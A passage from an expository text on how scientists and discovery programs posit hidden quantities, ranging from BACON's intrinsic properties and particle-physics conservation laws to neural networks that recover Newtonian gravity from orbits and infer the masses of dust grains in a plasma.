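Other researchers have trained language models on the reading times themselves. In 2026 Yoshida and colleagues did this for garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which mislead readers about their structure until a late word forces them to reread. Standard models greatly underestimate how hard these sentences are, but the retrained models reproduced the difficulty. Cotterell compares this way of handling anomalies to the search for Vulcan. The comparison is generous to retraining, which, unlike the Vulcan hypothesis, adds nothing that anyone could look for.

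A defender could test a retrained model on new sentences, and it might fail. Yoshida and colleagues' models, for example, did not reproduce a known difference between two kinds of relative clause. But such a failure refutes only that model, and supporters of the theory are free to train another. Cotterell draws a parallel with Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. If a physicist could define the force as whatever makes the equation true, the law would be empty. It has content because separate laws, such as the law of gravitation, fix the forces in advance.

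Cotterell's proposed solution is to derive the language model from something known about readers apart from their reading times, such as the limits of human memory. Hahn and colleagues partly did this in 2022 by assuming that readers retain only some of the preceding words and use their limited memory as efficiently as possible. Three experiments on sentences with nested clauses confirmed the resulting predictions, which differed sharply from those of ordinary surprisal theory. The memory component had a basis independent of reading times, but the underlying language model, GPT-2, did not.

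A laboratory could check any retrained model for wiggle room by shuffling the reading times among the words, retraining the model on the shuffled times and comparing the fit with the original. If the model fits the shuffled times about as well as the real ones, its fit to the real ones is no evidence for surprisal theory.

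## BACON's intrinsic properties and the conserved numbers of particle physics

Retraining a language model on reading times makes surprisal theory true by construction. A simpler version of this problem arose with the BACON programs in the early 1980s. Their formulas could relate only numbers, but experiments often involve objects identified only by a label, such as a particular wire. When a result depended on which object the experimenter used, BACON posited a hidden number for each object, called an intrinsic property. It calculated those numbers from the same results they were meant to explain.

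### Three batteries and three wires

Ohm's law states that the current in a circuit equals the battery's voltage divided by the wire's resistance. Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1982), in *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws*, gave a version called BACON.5 three batteries and three wires, identified only by letters, and the current for each of the nine pairs:

| | Wire X | Wire Y | Wire Z |
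|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 3.4763 | 4.8763 | 3.0590 |
| Battery B | 3.9781 | 5.5803 | 3.5007 |
| Battery C | 5.5629 | 7.8034 | 4.8952 |

BACON.5 starts with battery A. The current changes from wire to wire, and the program has no numbers describing the wires, so it posits a property, conductance, and sets each wire's conductance equal to its current with battery A. The two then match perfectly, but only because the program copied one into the other, and Langley and colleagues call the match "hardly surprising".

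The program then retrieves the same three conductances for the other batteries. With battery B, every current is 1.1444 times the wire's conductance, and with battery C it is 1.6003 times. BACON.5 treats these factors as a property of the batteries, which a physicist would call voltage, measured in units that make battery A's voltage 1. The resulting law is

current = conductance of the wire × voltage of the battery.

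This law describes nine currents with five free numbers, namely three conductances and the voltages of B and C. The currents in battery A's row set the conductances, so they don't test the law. In battery B's row, the current through wire X sets the voltage at 3.9781 ÷ 3.4763, or about 1.144. The law then correctly predicts the other two currents, 5.580 and 3.501. Battery C's row gives two more correct predictions in the same way, for a total of four tests. In general, m batteries and n wires give mn currents. Setting the values takes m + n − 1 of these, which leaves (m − 1)(n − 1) tests. There are therefore no tests with one battery, however many wires the experimenter tries, and 81 with ten batteries and ten wires.

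These tests can fail. Suppose battery B had an internal resistance of 0.5, on the scale where wire X has a resistance of 1.327. Its currents would then be about 0.83, 0.75 and 0.86 times the three conductances, and no single voltage would fit them. But Langley and colleagues assumed that internal resistance was negligible and calculated all nine currents from voltages and resistances they had chosen. The four successes therefore show that BACON.5 can find Ohm's law in data that follow it, but only measured currents could support the claim that real wires have a conductance.

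### When a definition becomes a test

Langley and colleagues did not regard the circular first step as a discovery. They write that positing an intrinsic property has little purpose unless the program can later retrieve its values in situations other than those that defined them. They add that retrieval is not always justified. Friction, for instance, depends on both surfaces in contact, so a value found for rubber on steel may be useless for rubber on ice. A program could always give each pair of surfaces its own number, but it would then need as many numbers as results and would test nothing. BACON.5 compares the values it gets under different conditions and reuses them elsewhere if a straight line relates them. Otherwise, it keeps each set tied to the conditions that produced it.

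Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, apply the same distinction to Joseph Black's law of heat. When someone mixes two liquids with masses M₁ and M₂ and temperatures T₁ and T₂, the final temperature is

(c₁M₁T₁ + c₂M₂T₂) ÷ (c₁M₁ + c₂M₂),

where c₁ and c₂ are the liquids' specific heats. An earlier version, BACON.4, posits specific heat when it finds that the result depends on which liquid it mixes with water. It defines the new property from one coefficient in its equations, and Langley and Zytkow call the match with that coefficient "tautological". The property also turns out to be linearly related to two other coefficients, which the definition didn't guarantee.

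Mixing liquids without water is a more demanding test. With water's specific heat set to 1, the program's values are 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for alcohol. By these values, equal masses of alcohol at 20 degrees and mercury at 80 degrees should settle at about 24 degrees, although the program did not use that pair to set either value. Zytkow's later program FAHRENHEIT also looked for the conditions under which such a law breaks down. For a small amount of water at 30 degrees and a much larger mass of mercury, it found that the law held only if the mercury started between −18 and 142 degrees. Outside that range, the mixture would reach the freezing or boiling point of water.

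BACON.5 could also avoid the circularity by checking whether the values it was about to assign were all multiples of one number. For hydrogen in water, ammonia and ethylene, the weight of hydrogen per unit volume of the compound was 0.0892, 0.1338 and 0.0892, which are 2, 3 and 2 times 0.0446. The corresponding divisors for oxygen and nitrogen were 0.715 and 0.625, about 16 and 14 times hydrogen's, which are the elements' relative atomic weights. Any list of numbers has a common divisor to within measurement error if the divisor is small enough, so finding one is evidence only because the multiples are small, which the procedure did not guarantee.

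### Reactions that never happen

Particle physicists posited hidden numbers for a different reason, to explain why certain reactions do not occur. A proton could decay into two lighter particles called pions without violating the conservation of energy or electric charge, but nobody has ever seen this happen. Physicists concluded that the proton carries some other quantity that pions lack, and that reactions conserve its total.

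Such a quantity is easy to invent. For the missing decay p → π⁺ + π⁰, we can assign the proton a value of 1 and both pions 0. The total would fall from 1 to 0, so the new conservation law forbids the decay. The same method works for any reaction in which some particle appears more often on one side than on the other, if we assign that particle 1 and every other particle 0. If the number has no other use, it is an ad hoc patch that restates the absence of one reaction.

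Reactions that do occur restrict the choice. Giving the 1 to the neutral pion, π⁰, would also forbid the decay, but it would forbid p + p → p + p + π⁰ too, which physicists observe. Giving it to the proton lets that reaction balance. Physicists also observe π⁻ + p → π⁰ + n, which balances only if the neutron, n, has a value of 1, so this reaction sets the neutron's value but tests nothing. The reaction p + p → p + n + π⁺ is a test because it involves only particles whose values are already fixed, and it balances, since 2 = 1 + 1 + 0. A number is more than bookkeeping if it can be used to keep making correct predictions about reactions that were not on the original list. For example, the same values forbid a neutron from decaying into a positive and a negative pion, which nobody has observed.

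Kocabas (1991), in *Conflict Resolution as Discovery in Particle Physics*, automated this reasoning in a program called BR-3. Its input was a list of 36 particles with their electric charges, 14 observed reactions and four reactions that physicists had never observed. Whenever the known laws allowed an unobserved reaction, BR-3 posited a new quantity and looked for values of −1, 0 or 1 that would forbid the reaction. It then solved for the other particles' values so that every observed reaction balanced, and backtracked when there was no solution. It arrived at two quantities that physicists already used, lepton number (carried by electrons, muons and neutrinos) and baryon number (carried by protons, neutrons and some heavier particles).

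To measure what the new laws added, Kocabas listed 648 conceivable decays of the neutron into two particles. Conservation of charge allowed 228 of them, adding lepton number reduced this to 157, and adding baryon number left 34. The reduction shows that the posits prohibit a great deal, as Popper wanted, but it is a weak test of their accuracy because physicists know of no neutron decay into just two of these particles. A law that forbade all 648 would have scored perfectly, so the observed reactions are needed to detect laws that forbid too much.

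BR-3 could also fail to find a posit. Strangeness, another quantity in particle physics, takes values from −3 to 3, and some reactions do not conserve it. BR-3 tried every assignment its rules allowed, found none that balanced the observed reactions, and left the missing reaction unexplained. The ability to fail is useful in a program that generates posits, but here BR-3 missed a real quantity, partly because Kocabas had limited the values to keep the search short.

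### Many sets of numbers for the same reactions

BR-3's answers sometimes depended on the order of its data. Kocabas once withheld the electric charges and had the program recover them from the reactions. For some orderings, it gave the electron a charge of 0 and the neutrino a charge of 1, and every listed reaction still balanced. Each value is the particle's true charge plus its lepton number. The reactions conserve both quantities, so they also conserve the sum.

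In another run, BR-3 merged baryon number and lepton number into a single quantity. The merged number fitted all the reactions supplied until then, but it would allow a proton to decay into an electron and two positive pions, which the separate numbers forbid. When Kocabas added an unobserved reaction that the merged number allowed, the program posited a separate lepton number.

Valdés-Pérez (1994), in *Algebraic Reasoning About Reactions*, took on the same task with a program called PAULI, which replaced BR-3's trial and error with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems with linear constraints. Valdés-Pérez and Erdmann (1994), in *Systematic Induction and Parsimony of Phenomenological Conservation Laws*, proved that if conservation laws can account for a set of reaction data, one law is enough unless someone imposes further constraints. This makes the merging look less like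 a quirk of BR-3.

Two conserved numbers can be combined into one by adding the first to some multiple of the second. The sum fails to balance in every reaction that either number forbids, except where the two imbalances cancel, and for a finite list of reactions one can always choose a multiple that avoids cancellation. A list of missing reactions therefore cannot determine how many hidden quantities there are. The usual preference for fewer posits would favour the single law, even though it may wrongly allow reactions that are not on the list.

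Schulte (2008), in *How Particle Physics Cut Nature At Its Joints*, avoids this by choosing laws that rule out as many reactions as possible while allowing every observed one. *Discovering Conservation Laws Via Matrix Search* (2010), a later presentation of this linear-algebra method, represents a reaction by counting each particle before it and subtracting the count after it. For the neutron decay n → p + e⁻ + ν̄, where ν̄ is an antineutrino, the counts are 1 for the neutron and −1 for each of the three products. A reaction conserves a quantity if the counts, each multiplied by that particle's value of the quantity, add up to 0. Baryon number is 1 for the neutron and proton and 0 for the electron and antineutrino, so the total is 1 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 0.

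Observed reactions then limit which unobserved ones a conserved number can forbid. Since p + p → p + p + π⁰ occurs, the neutral pion must carry 0 of every such number, so if physicists became convinced that the same collision never produces two neutral pions, no new number could explain why. Physicists can always invent a number that forbids a single missing reaction, but they can't always find one that also balances in every observed reaction.

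Schulte applied the rule to 205 observed reactions, 199 of them decays. The strictest possible laws were equivalent to the conservation of electric charge, baryon number, and electron, muon and tau lepton number. These are the laws of the Standard Model as it stood before 1998. The calculation used all 205 reactions, so it did not predict any of them, but it showed that no further independent law of this type is consistent with them.

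Infinitely many other sets of numbers forbid exactly the same reactions. For example, we can double baryon number, or replace it with baryon number plus muon number. Schulte narrows the choice by requiring that each particle carry at most one of the quantities other than electric charge. A set of laws that meets this condition need not exist, but Schulte proves that if any do, they all divide the particles into the same families. For these data, those are the families physicists use. Baryons are also exactly the particles made of three quarks, which is a reason besides the reactions to group them together.

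Electric charge has a kind of support that the other numbers lack, because it produces a field and responds to one. A physicist can see that the electron is charged by watching its path bend near a magnet, and can therefore reject BR-3's neutral electron without looking at any reactions. Schulte quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's regret that baryon number does not seem to be the source of a field. Another physicist whom Schulte quotes calls the conservation of lepton number "arbitrary" and without basis "in more fundamental ideas". By Schindler's definition, that would make the law ad hoc, despite its long record of correct predictions.

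A conservation law can fail after a long record of success. Experiments around 1998 to 2000 established that neutrinos have mass and change type in flight. When a muon neutrino becomes a tau neutrino, muon number falls from 1 to 0, so it is not strictly conserved, though total lepton number is unchanged. Schulte left such reactions out of the analysis. The Particle Data Group's *Tests of Number Conservation Laws* still tracks experiments on the separate lepton families, total lepton number, baryon number and electric charge.

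Unseen particles make it even easier to balance a reaction. In *Simultaneous Discovery of Conservation Laws and Hidden Particles With Smith Matrix Decomposition*, Schulte lets a program posit hidden particles along with conserved quantities. A hidden particle can carry away whatever an observed reaction seems to lose, so adding enough of them will always make the reaction balance. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in this way in 1930, to account for energy missing from radioactive decays, and physicists did not detect it until 1956.

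### Chosen variables and clean data

A common objection to these programs is that people did the hard part for them by choosing the relevant variables and supplying clean data. Langley and colleagues conceded much of this in 1982. BACON.5 had data on batteries, wires and currents but did not represent the fact that a wire must be connected to a battery before a current flows. It could find laws without this information only because its designers had "carefully selected" the variables. It could handle modest noise by treating nearly equal values as equal and ignoring a small share of exceptions. *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) describes its successor, BACON.6, which tolerated much more noise but needed the user to specify which forms of law to consider.

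They replied that they were looking for methods sufficient to make such discoveries, not trying to reproduce the history. Valdés-Pérez (1996), in *Computer science research on scientific discovery*, goes further and calls the objection irrelevant. All scientists rely on what their predecessors worked out, including which variables matter, and nobody dismisses a co-author's contribution because the co-author had colleagues. Valdés-Pérez judges a program by whether it automates some piece of scientific reasoning that computers could not do before.

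This is a good answer to the charge that the programs achieved nothing, but it does not help in judging a posit. Someone who picks the variables because they already know Ohm's law skips all the variables that would have led nowhere, and no search penalty accounts for them. This does little harm in a rediscovery, because the evidence for conductance and baryon number comes from elsewhere. With a new posit, the same selection could make a chance pattern look like a law.

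Later systems need less help with noisy data. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a program that proposed its own physical concepts and recovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation from a large, noisy set of mechanics experiments. NYU Abu Dhabi's *New Study Shows AI Recreates Foundations of Particle Physics* reports that AI recovered families of particles and a known pattern relating mass to spin. According to Middle East AI News' *AI rediscovers the Laws of Particle Physics from raw data*, the AI used relatively simple methods on data from the 1950s and 1960s, with no theory built in. But physicists had already decided that mass and spin were worth measuring, so they had partly chosen the variables.

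Some programs have found conserved quantities that experts did not know. According to IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, a program called SID found 14 in a fluid mechanics problem where specialists knew of 12, and three in a model of atmospheric chemistry where they knew of two. SID works from a system's equations, so anyone can check a proposed quantity by calculating whether it stays constant under those equations. For the atmospheric model, this check doesn't show whether real air conserves the quantity, which depends on how accurate the model is.

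## Neural networks trained on planetary orbits

Telescopes record a planet's position but not its mass, so anyone who explains orbits by gravity has to posit masses. Two teams have trained neural networks on orbits and then looked for Newton's law of gravitation inside them. One team recovered the law, along with good estimates of most of the masses. The other team's network predicted orbits extremely well, but the team found no sign of the law in how it handled new tasks.

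### A network with a place for mass

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues used the motions of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kilograms. The data, from NASA's HORIZONS service, gave positions and velocities at 30-minute intervals from January 1980 to January 2013. The team trained on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and kept the last three for validation.

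They used a graph network, which represents objects as points and the relations between them as links. Each body i had one adjustable number, vᵢ, that stayed the same throughout, and each of the 465 pairs of bodies had a link. For each pair, the network took the two bodies' numbers and the displacement between them, and computed an interaction F. It then calculated

acceleration of body i = (sum of F over all the other bodies) ÷ vᵢ.

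This is Newton's second law, with v in place of mass. The network also applied −F to the other body in each pair, which is Newton's third law. Training adjusted the values of v and the function for F together until the accelerations matched the data. The team fixed the Sun's v at 1 but supplied no other masses and did not specify how F depends on mass or distance.

In the validation years, the predicted accelerations had an average error of about 0.2 per cent. When the network continued from its own predictions, these errors built up, and the simulated orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. The learned numbers differed from the known masses by about 9.1 per cent on average.

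Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the function for F, using 500 examples and the four operations of arithmetic. The program tried more than 100 million formulas and scored them by how much accuracy they gained for their added complexity. The best was

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** ÷ r³,

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and r is its length. This is Newton's inverse-square law, since the length of **r** cancels one of the three powers of r. When the team replaced the network's function with this formula and fitted the masses again, the mean error fell to about 1.6 per cent. The simulated orbits then followed the data as closely as a Newtonian calculation with the correct masses.

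A search penalty for picking one formula out of 100 million would be about 18.4, the natural log of 100 million. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from, which is better evidence that it is more than a lucky pick. The symbolic regression fitted the formula only to the network's outputs, errors included, so the procedure did not guarantee an improvement.

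### A network that only predicts positions

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the general-purpose type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position of planets in simulated solar systems. They simulated 10 million systems with up to ten planets each and wrote each system as a sequence of positions, rounding every coordinate to one of 7,000 values. On new systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

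Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by treating them as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. His rules did not mention force, and they said nothing about falling objects or tides. To find out whether the transformer had gone beyond rules of this sort, Vafa and colleagues devised what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill the gaps in limited data in one way rather than another. A few examples are consistent with countless rules, so the rule that a learner extrapolates to gives away its bias. For orbits, the probe works as follows:

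1. Write down the state that Newtonian mechanics uses to determine what happens next, namely the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent 100 small tasks. Each one pairs 100 points from different orbits with numbers calculated from the state by a randomly chosen linear formula.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each task, which means briefly continuing its training on the new examples.
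4. Give all 100 copies the same unseen orbits and record their outputs.
5. Compare these outputs with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the Newtonian state directly and learns the same tasks.

If the transformer represents orbits by their Newtonian state, every copy should give nearly the same output for two orbits in nearly the same state. But the transformer often gave different outputs for orbits in very similar states, and similar outputs for orbits in very different ones.

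Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force itself. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the predictions elsewhere were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five different samples. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them. The program returned these formulas instead:

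| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) ÷ (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. If m₁ is in solar masses, as in the simulations, the second formula is nearly constant at about 0.54. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and here it could use sines, cosines and exponentials, so these results shouldn't be read as the transformer's theories of gravity. The disagreement between samples is more informative, because the same procedure returned Newton's law all five times when Vafa and colleagues applied it to an oracle's predictions.

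The researchers also ran a small test on three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told what the values were, and had to predict the rest. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, but they did not apply it to unlabelled numbers that followed it.

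### Why the results differ

The graph network could compute an acceleration only from a force between two bodies and a number for each body. The transformer had no such restriction and was trained only to predict the next position, for which an ellipse is enough. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves produced legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, but when the team fine-tuned one to reproduce the board, it often gave a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves.

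A fairly small change in a transformer's input can shift it from representing ellipses to representing forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simulated orbits, varied how many past positions the models received, and tested which quantities a linear formula could recover from their internal activity. With 100 past positions, the formula recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two, it recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

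Simple arithmetic explains much of this. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

A network that receives two positions already has the first two terms, so it can improve its prediction only by working out the acceleration. Limiting the input therefore has part of the effect that Newton's second law had for Lemos and colleagues. Giving every star in these simulations the same mass also helped, because two positions give a velocity but not an acceleration, and so cannot show how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls. A network would need at least three positions for that.

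The transformers that received more past positions also predicted orbits better. A researcher who chose the most accurate of these networks would have picked the one that represents ellipses, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that a network has found the mechanism.

Liu and colleagues also found a more basic problem with Vafa and colleagues' transformer. It treats rounded coordinates as separate symbols, so it had to learn that neighbouring values are close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. As a result, it cannot calculate distances well, or the forces that depend on them.

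Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, raise a more serious objection, that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear formula to predict the force from its internal activity. On systems unlike those in training, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. A linear formula applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force easier to recover with a linear formula. The stars in the fine-tuning data all had the same mass, and the team found that fine-tuning on these data weakened the network's internal representations of speed and distance.

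Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues studied a network that predicted a simulated supernova explosion badly. When they read the energy from the network, the errors were about 140 per cent without fine-tuning and 18 per cent with full fine-tuning, apparently because full fine-tuning taught the network the new task from scratch.

These results weaken the case that the transformer had learned nothing about force, but they don't show that it contained Newton's law. The linear readout was off by about 24.5 per cent on average. Symbolic regression on it gave a 1/r² term plus an extra expression involving the distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r². Internò and colleagues also needed the true forces to fit the readout, and nobody would have such values for a new physical quantity.

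A network may make little use of a physical quantity that can be read from it. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) gave orbit-predicting transformers extra training tasks based on physical quantities. Learning to predict angular momentum improved the transformers' forecasts of planetary positions, although they did not use that output when forecasting. But better readings of a physical quantity did not reliably lead to better long-run forecasts.

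### How far this counts as discovery

Lemos and colleagues say their method worked only because they built in Newton's second and third laws and the symmetries of space. They also made the search easier by measuring distances on a logarithmic scale. The method still had to learn from the data how the force depends on the masses and the distance, as well as the masses of 30 bodies.

The second law says little when nothing else fixes the force, so the numbers get their meaning from the third law. If two bodies pull on each other with equal force, the sizes of the accelerations they cause satisfy

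vᵢ ÷ vⱼ = (acceleration of j caused by i) ÷ (acceleration of i caused by j).

A body that accelerates a thousandth as much as its partner must have a number a thousand times larger. The physicist Ernst Mach proposed defining mass by this ratio in the nineteenth century. As with BACON's batteries and wires, each body's single number then has to fit all 30 pairs the body belongs to. This could have failed, since one number per body would not have been enough if, for example, the bodies had also carried large electric charges.

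However, the data already depended partly on Newton's law of gravitation. They came from HORIZONS, which supplies positions that astronomers calculate by using that law to fit orbits to measurements from telescopes, radar and spacecraft. Lemos and colleagues describe the data as observations, but nobody observed a faint moon like Phoebe every 30 minutes for 33 years. The network therefore recovered a law that had helped to generate its data, much as BACON.5 recovered Ohm's law from currents that its designers had computed.

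The HORIZONS calculation also includes the effects of general relativity, so the extra advance of Mercury's perihelion is in the data. That advance comes from a change of less than one part in a million in Mercury's acceleration, which is far too small to detect with errors of 0.2 per cent. The study is good evidence that the method can fill in a missing law when the surrounding theory is nearly right, but it gives little reason to think the method would detect a fault in that theory.

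### Which hidden values the data can fix

A latent variable is identifiable if the data, together with the accepted assumptions, allow only one value for it. The Sun's mass is not identifiable from orbits alone. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius a and period T, Newton's laws give

G × (mass of the Sun) = 4π²a³ ÷ T².

The Earth's orbit gives the product of G and the Sun's mass, about 1.33 × 10²⁰ cubic metres per second squared. If we double every mass in the solar system and halve G, every orbit stays the same. This is why Lemos and colleagues had to fix the Sun's mass, and why the value of G they recovered is relative to a reference mass. To get the Sun's mass in kilograms, physicists needed a different kind of experiment, which Henry Cavendish performed in 1798 by measuring the pull between lead balls in a laboratory.

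Even with the Sun's mass fixed, some other masses can't be identified from the data. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so Mercury's orbit would look the same if Mercury were twice as heavy. Only its pull on other bodies could reveal the difference, and Mercury has no moons. Lemos and colleagues found that the bodies with the least gravitational influence tended to have the worst mass estimates. When they imposed Newton's formula, the correlation between influence and error strengthened from −0.64 to −0.87. This is reassuring because the errors were concentrated where Newton's theory implies the data contain little information.

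The same problem affects the test of the transformer. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but in most of Vafa and colleagues' simulations the planets did not pull on one another and the star hardly moved. Even someone who knew Newton's laws could not have calculated the full force from the simulated positions. The oracle did not have this problem because it received the masses as inputs.

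Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. When testing the strength of the force, they included two true values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the model only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move. That model also did poorly, and symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁ ÷ eʳ. Missing information about mass may have made the task harder, but it does not explain the failure.

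### Variables without names

Data can sometimes show how many hidden variables a system has without showing what they are. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) used videos of nine moving systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. They trained a network to compress each pair of frames into a list of numbers and predict the next frames from it. To estimate how many independent variables the lists depended on, they treated each list as a point and measured how quickly its number of neighbours grew with distance. That number grows in proportion to the distance if the points lie along a line, and to its square if they lie on a surface. A second network then compressed each list to the estimated number of variables.

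A rigid double pendulum, in which one arm swings from the end of another, has four state variables, two angles and two angular velocities. Chen and colleagues' *Appendix* gives an estimate of 4.71. The estimate was 5.34 for a version with a spring in place of the upper arm, which has six variables, and 4.89 for a kinetic sculpture called a swing stick, which has four. The team rounded to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, which gave the right answer each time. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given five for all three. The correct counts therefore depended partly on knowledge of mechanics, and the same rule may not apply to a fire, for which the program returned 24 variables.

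The variables themselves were harder to interpret. Columbia Engineering (2022) reports that two of the four for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones.

We should expect this if the program's only goal is to predict the video. Suppose a single pendulum has angle θ and angular velocity ω, both expressed as plain numbers. The variables p = θ + ω and q = θ − ω describe it equally well, because θ = (p + q)/2 and ω = (p − q)/2. Every forecast made with one pair converts exactly into a forecast made with the other, so no video can be evidence for one pair over the other. More complicated combinations also work, as long as θ and ω can be recovered from them.

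Chen and colleagues found that their four variables carried much of the familiar information about the double pendulum. Another network, trained on labelled examples, could recover the pendulum's angles from them to within about 10 degrees. Its estimates of the angular velocities were less accurate, with errors of about 88 and 127 degrees per second. The individual variables thus resemble the interchangeable sets of conserved numbers in particle physics.

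A follow-up, *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), looks for state variables that people can interpret as well as use for prediction. Interpretability would make the variables more useful, but it would not make one set more real than an equivalent one. The masses that Lemos and colleagues recovered are less arbitrary because the laws built into their network rule out such mixtures of variables. For example, if the team had used the square of each mass, the forces within each pair of bodies would no longer have been equal and opposite.

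## Hidden quantities measured a second way in dusty plasma and in mug shots

Lemos and colleagues could check the masses in their network against values astronomers already knew. When a quantity is new, there are no known values to compare it with, so the best check is often to measure it again by a different method. In 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin compared more than a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The estimates came from phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny grains in water and the blue of the sky, and they roughly agreed. This convinced most of the remaining sceptics that molecules exist, since the agreement would otherwise have been a remarkable coincidence.

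Two recent studies tried this kind of check on quantities from neural networks. One inferred the masses of dust grains in an electrified gas, and the other looked for facial features that predict whether a judge will jail someone.

### Forces between grains of dust

A dusty plasma is an ionised gas with dust floating in it, as in Saturn's rings. The grains usually pick up a negative charge and repel one another, but the surrounding plasma screens the repulsion, so it fades quickly with distance. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues used neural networks to infer the forces between grains from their motion.

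The Emory University team shook plastic spheres about a hundredth of a millimetre across into argon at roughly a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. An electrically driven metal disc turned the argon into plasma and repelled the spheres, which hovered about 4 millimetres above it. A magnet inside the disc stirred the ions and kept the spheres moving. The team needed this motion because it could learn little from spheres at rest about how the force changes with distance. A sheet of laser light swept through the cloud 200 times a second while a camera took 8,000 pictures a second, which gave each sphere's position in three dimensions.

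Ions stream down past each sphere at more than 2 kilometres per second and leave a wake below it that acts like a positive charge. If one sphere floats above another, the upper sphere's wake attracts the lower one, but the lower sphere's wake has much less effect on the upper one. The forces between them are therefore non-reciprocal, meaning not equal and opposite. (Newton's third law still holds overall, because the ions carry off the difference in momentum.) Lemos and colleagues had built equal and opposite forces into their network. That assumption would have been wrong here, and Yu and colleagues left it out.

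They did build in Newton's second law, and they divided a sphere's horizontal acceleration into three parts:

acceleration = push from the other spheres + push from the surroundings − γ × velocity,

where each push is a force divided by the sphere's mass and γ measures the drag of the gas. A separate network supplied each part. The network for the push between two spheres received their horizontal distance, their heights and a size label for each. The network for the surroundings received one sphere's position and size label, and the drag network received the size label alone. Since heavier spheres float lower, the team used each sphere's average height as its size label.

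Limiting the inputs this way helps separate forces that the camera records only as a sum. For example, the network for pairs isn't given the two spheres' horizontal position in the chamber, so its output can't easily include the force that holds the whole cloud in place.

The team trained the three networks together on five recordings of 9 to 18 spheres. They repeatedly trained on nine-tenths of a recording and tested on the remaining tenth, and the average R² on the test data was between 0.991 and 0.996. As Yu and colleagues point out, this shows only that the total force is right. If a model made the spheres repel too strongly, an error in the force from the surroundings could offset the excess.

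The forces between pairs looked as theory had predicted. When one of two nearly identical spheres floated 0.15 millimetres above the other, the force on the upper one was up to twice as strong as the force on the lower one. At a vertical gap of 0.3 millimetres, the upper sphere attracted the lower one. When the spheres were level, the two forces were equally strong, although nothing in the networks required them to be.

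### Two estimates of each mass

Because the forces are equal at the same height, the team could use Mach's method of comparing masses by the ratio of their accelerations. For one pair, multiplying one acceleration curve by 2.6 made it match the other, so one sphere was 2.6 times as heavy as the other.

To get charges as well as masses, the team fitted the pair network's output at equal heights with a standard formula for screened repulsion:

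mass × acceleration = (A/ρ) × (1/ρ + 1/λ) × e^(−ρ/λ).

Here ρ is the distance between the spheres, λ is the screening length, which sets how quickly the force fades with distance, and A is proportional to the product of the two charges. Dividing every mass by four and every charge by two leaves all the accelerations unchanged, so the overall scale of the masses and charges cannot be determined from the motion. The team set it by requiring the largest spheres to have an average mass of 1.65 nanograms, the manufacturer's figure.

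The drag gives another estimate. Gas slows small spheres more than large ones, and for these spheres in argon, a law due to Paul Epstein gives

γ = 12.2 × pressure ÷ diameter,

with the pressure in pascals, the diameter in micrometres and γ per second. At 1 pascal, γ should be about 0.95 for a sphere 12.8 micrometres across and 1.53 for one 8 micrometres across. The diameter and the density of the plastic then give the mass. Because mass depends on the cube of the diameter, a 10 per cent error in γ becomes an error of roughly 30 per cent in the mass. Yu and colleagues nevertheless found excellent agreement between the two estimates across the five experiments.

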